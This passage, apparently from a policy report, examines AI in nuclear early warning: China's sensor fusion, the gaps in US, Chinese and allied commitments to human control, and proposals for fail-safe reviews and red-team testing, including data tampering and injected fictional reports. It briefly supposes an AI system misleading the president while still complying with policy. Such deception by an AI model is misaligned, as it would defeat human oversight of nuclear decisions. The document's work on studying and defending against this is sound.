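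Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion doesn't rule out a two-sensor rule and that China's secrecy makes high confidence impossible. China would have good reason to keep such a rule out of technical journals, so its absence there is weak evidence that no rule exists. Chinese experts also know the danger. A writer in the army's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated retaliation, and Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to maintain such a system. They show that Chinese research is moving towards fused verdicts, but the rules that commanders follow remain unknown.

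They also suggest they would change their minds given evidence that fused results are only advisory, that China runs a separate algorithm for each type of sensor, or that Chinese leaders are discussing false alarms more openly. Separate algorithms would be a sensible design for any country, because operators could use AI on each sensor's data and still compare two independent results.

### What governments have promised

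Official commitments protect human control of a launch much more clearly than human control of a warning. The differences lie in a few words.

| Text | What people must control | Does it cover warning? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions | Apparently, depending on what counts as "critical" |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
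| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | The execution of the president's nuclear decisions | No |

The first text is the broadest because a missile warning clearly informs the president. Britain and France adopted versions of it later in 2022. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that American officials then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China. The result was much simpler, and Vaddi describes it as the same sentence in each government's account of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, rather than an agreement. Scharre and Depp consider it a valuable first step.

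Section 1638 is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that misled the president would not breach that principle if people then carried out the resulting order.

Both designs in the example would satisfy the second and third texts, since a president decides and people carry out the order. The assessment design might even satisfy the first, because an officer would read the AI's conclusion before passing it on. None of the three texts specifies whether that officer must see the underlying data, whether readings from two sensors must appear separately, or how to test a confidence score.

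They also don't address what happens before a launch. The New Republic reports that AI is entering systems meant to predict when a country is about to use a nuclear weapon, an approach called "left of launch". Before a launch, there is no burning motor for satellites to detect and no missile in flight for radar to track, so dual phenomenology can't be applied in the usual way. A false prediction could still lead to a pre-emptive strike.

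More detailed rules may exist in secret. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reports that Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said in September 2025 that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command. Messmer suggests extending the American and Chinese commitment to every nuclear state. Vaddi points out that compliance would be hard to check because governments closely guard how their armed forces use AI.

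### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's main proposal is that every nuclear state should conduct a fail-safe review of its own systems that accounts for AI. This is an independent, periodic examination of how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement remains central. The organisation warns that AI may undermine all three assumptions. It wants reviewers to first identify where AI is used, including in intelligence and decision support, and what weaknesses it introduces.

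A country can carry out this kind of review without waiting for its rivals or revealing its secrets, which makes the proposal more practical than a treaty. But that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the review was thorough. A review also can't produce the missing data on real attacks, so it is better at finding faults than at showing that an AI assessment is reliable.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposed risk framework is more specific about testing. It would measure how often a model invents information under realistic conditions, and would have testers attack the system, for example by tampering with its training data. It would also test operators and AI together when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* adds a useful test in which staff deliberately introduce faults to see whether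 fictional reports from exercises can get into live systems. It also calls for a lasting record of where each report came from.

Reviewers could test whether the officers can check the software independently by switching off the AI during an exercise. If the officers couldn't assess the satellite and radar data themselves within the three minutes allowed in the example, the system would depend on the AI's judgement even though a person still had to approve every warning.
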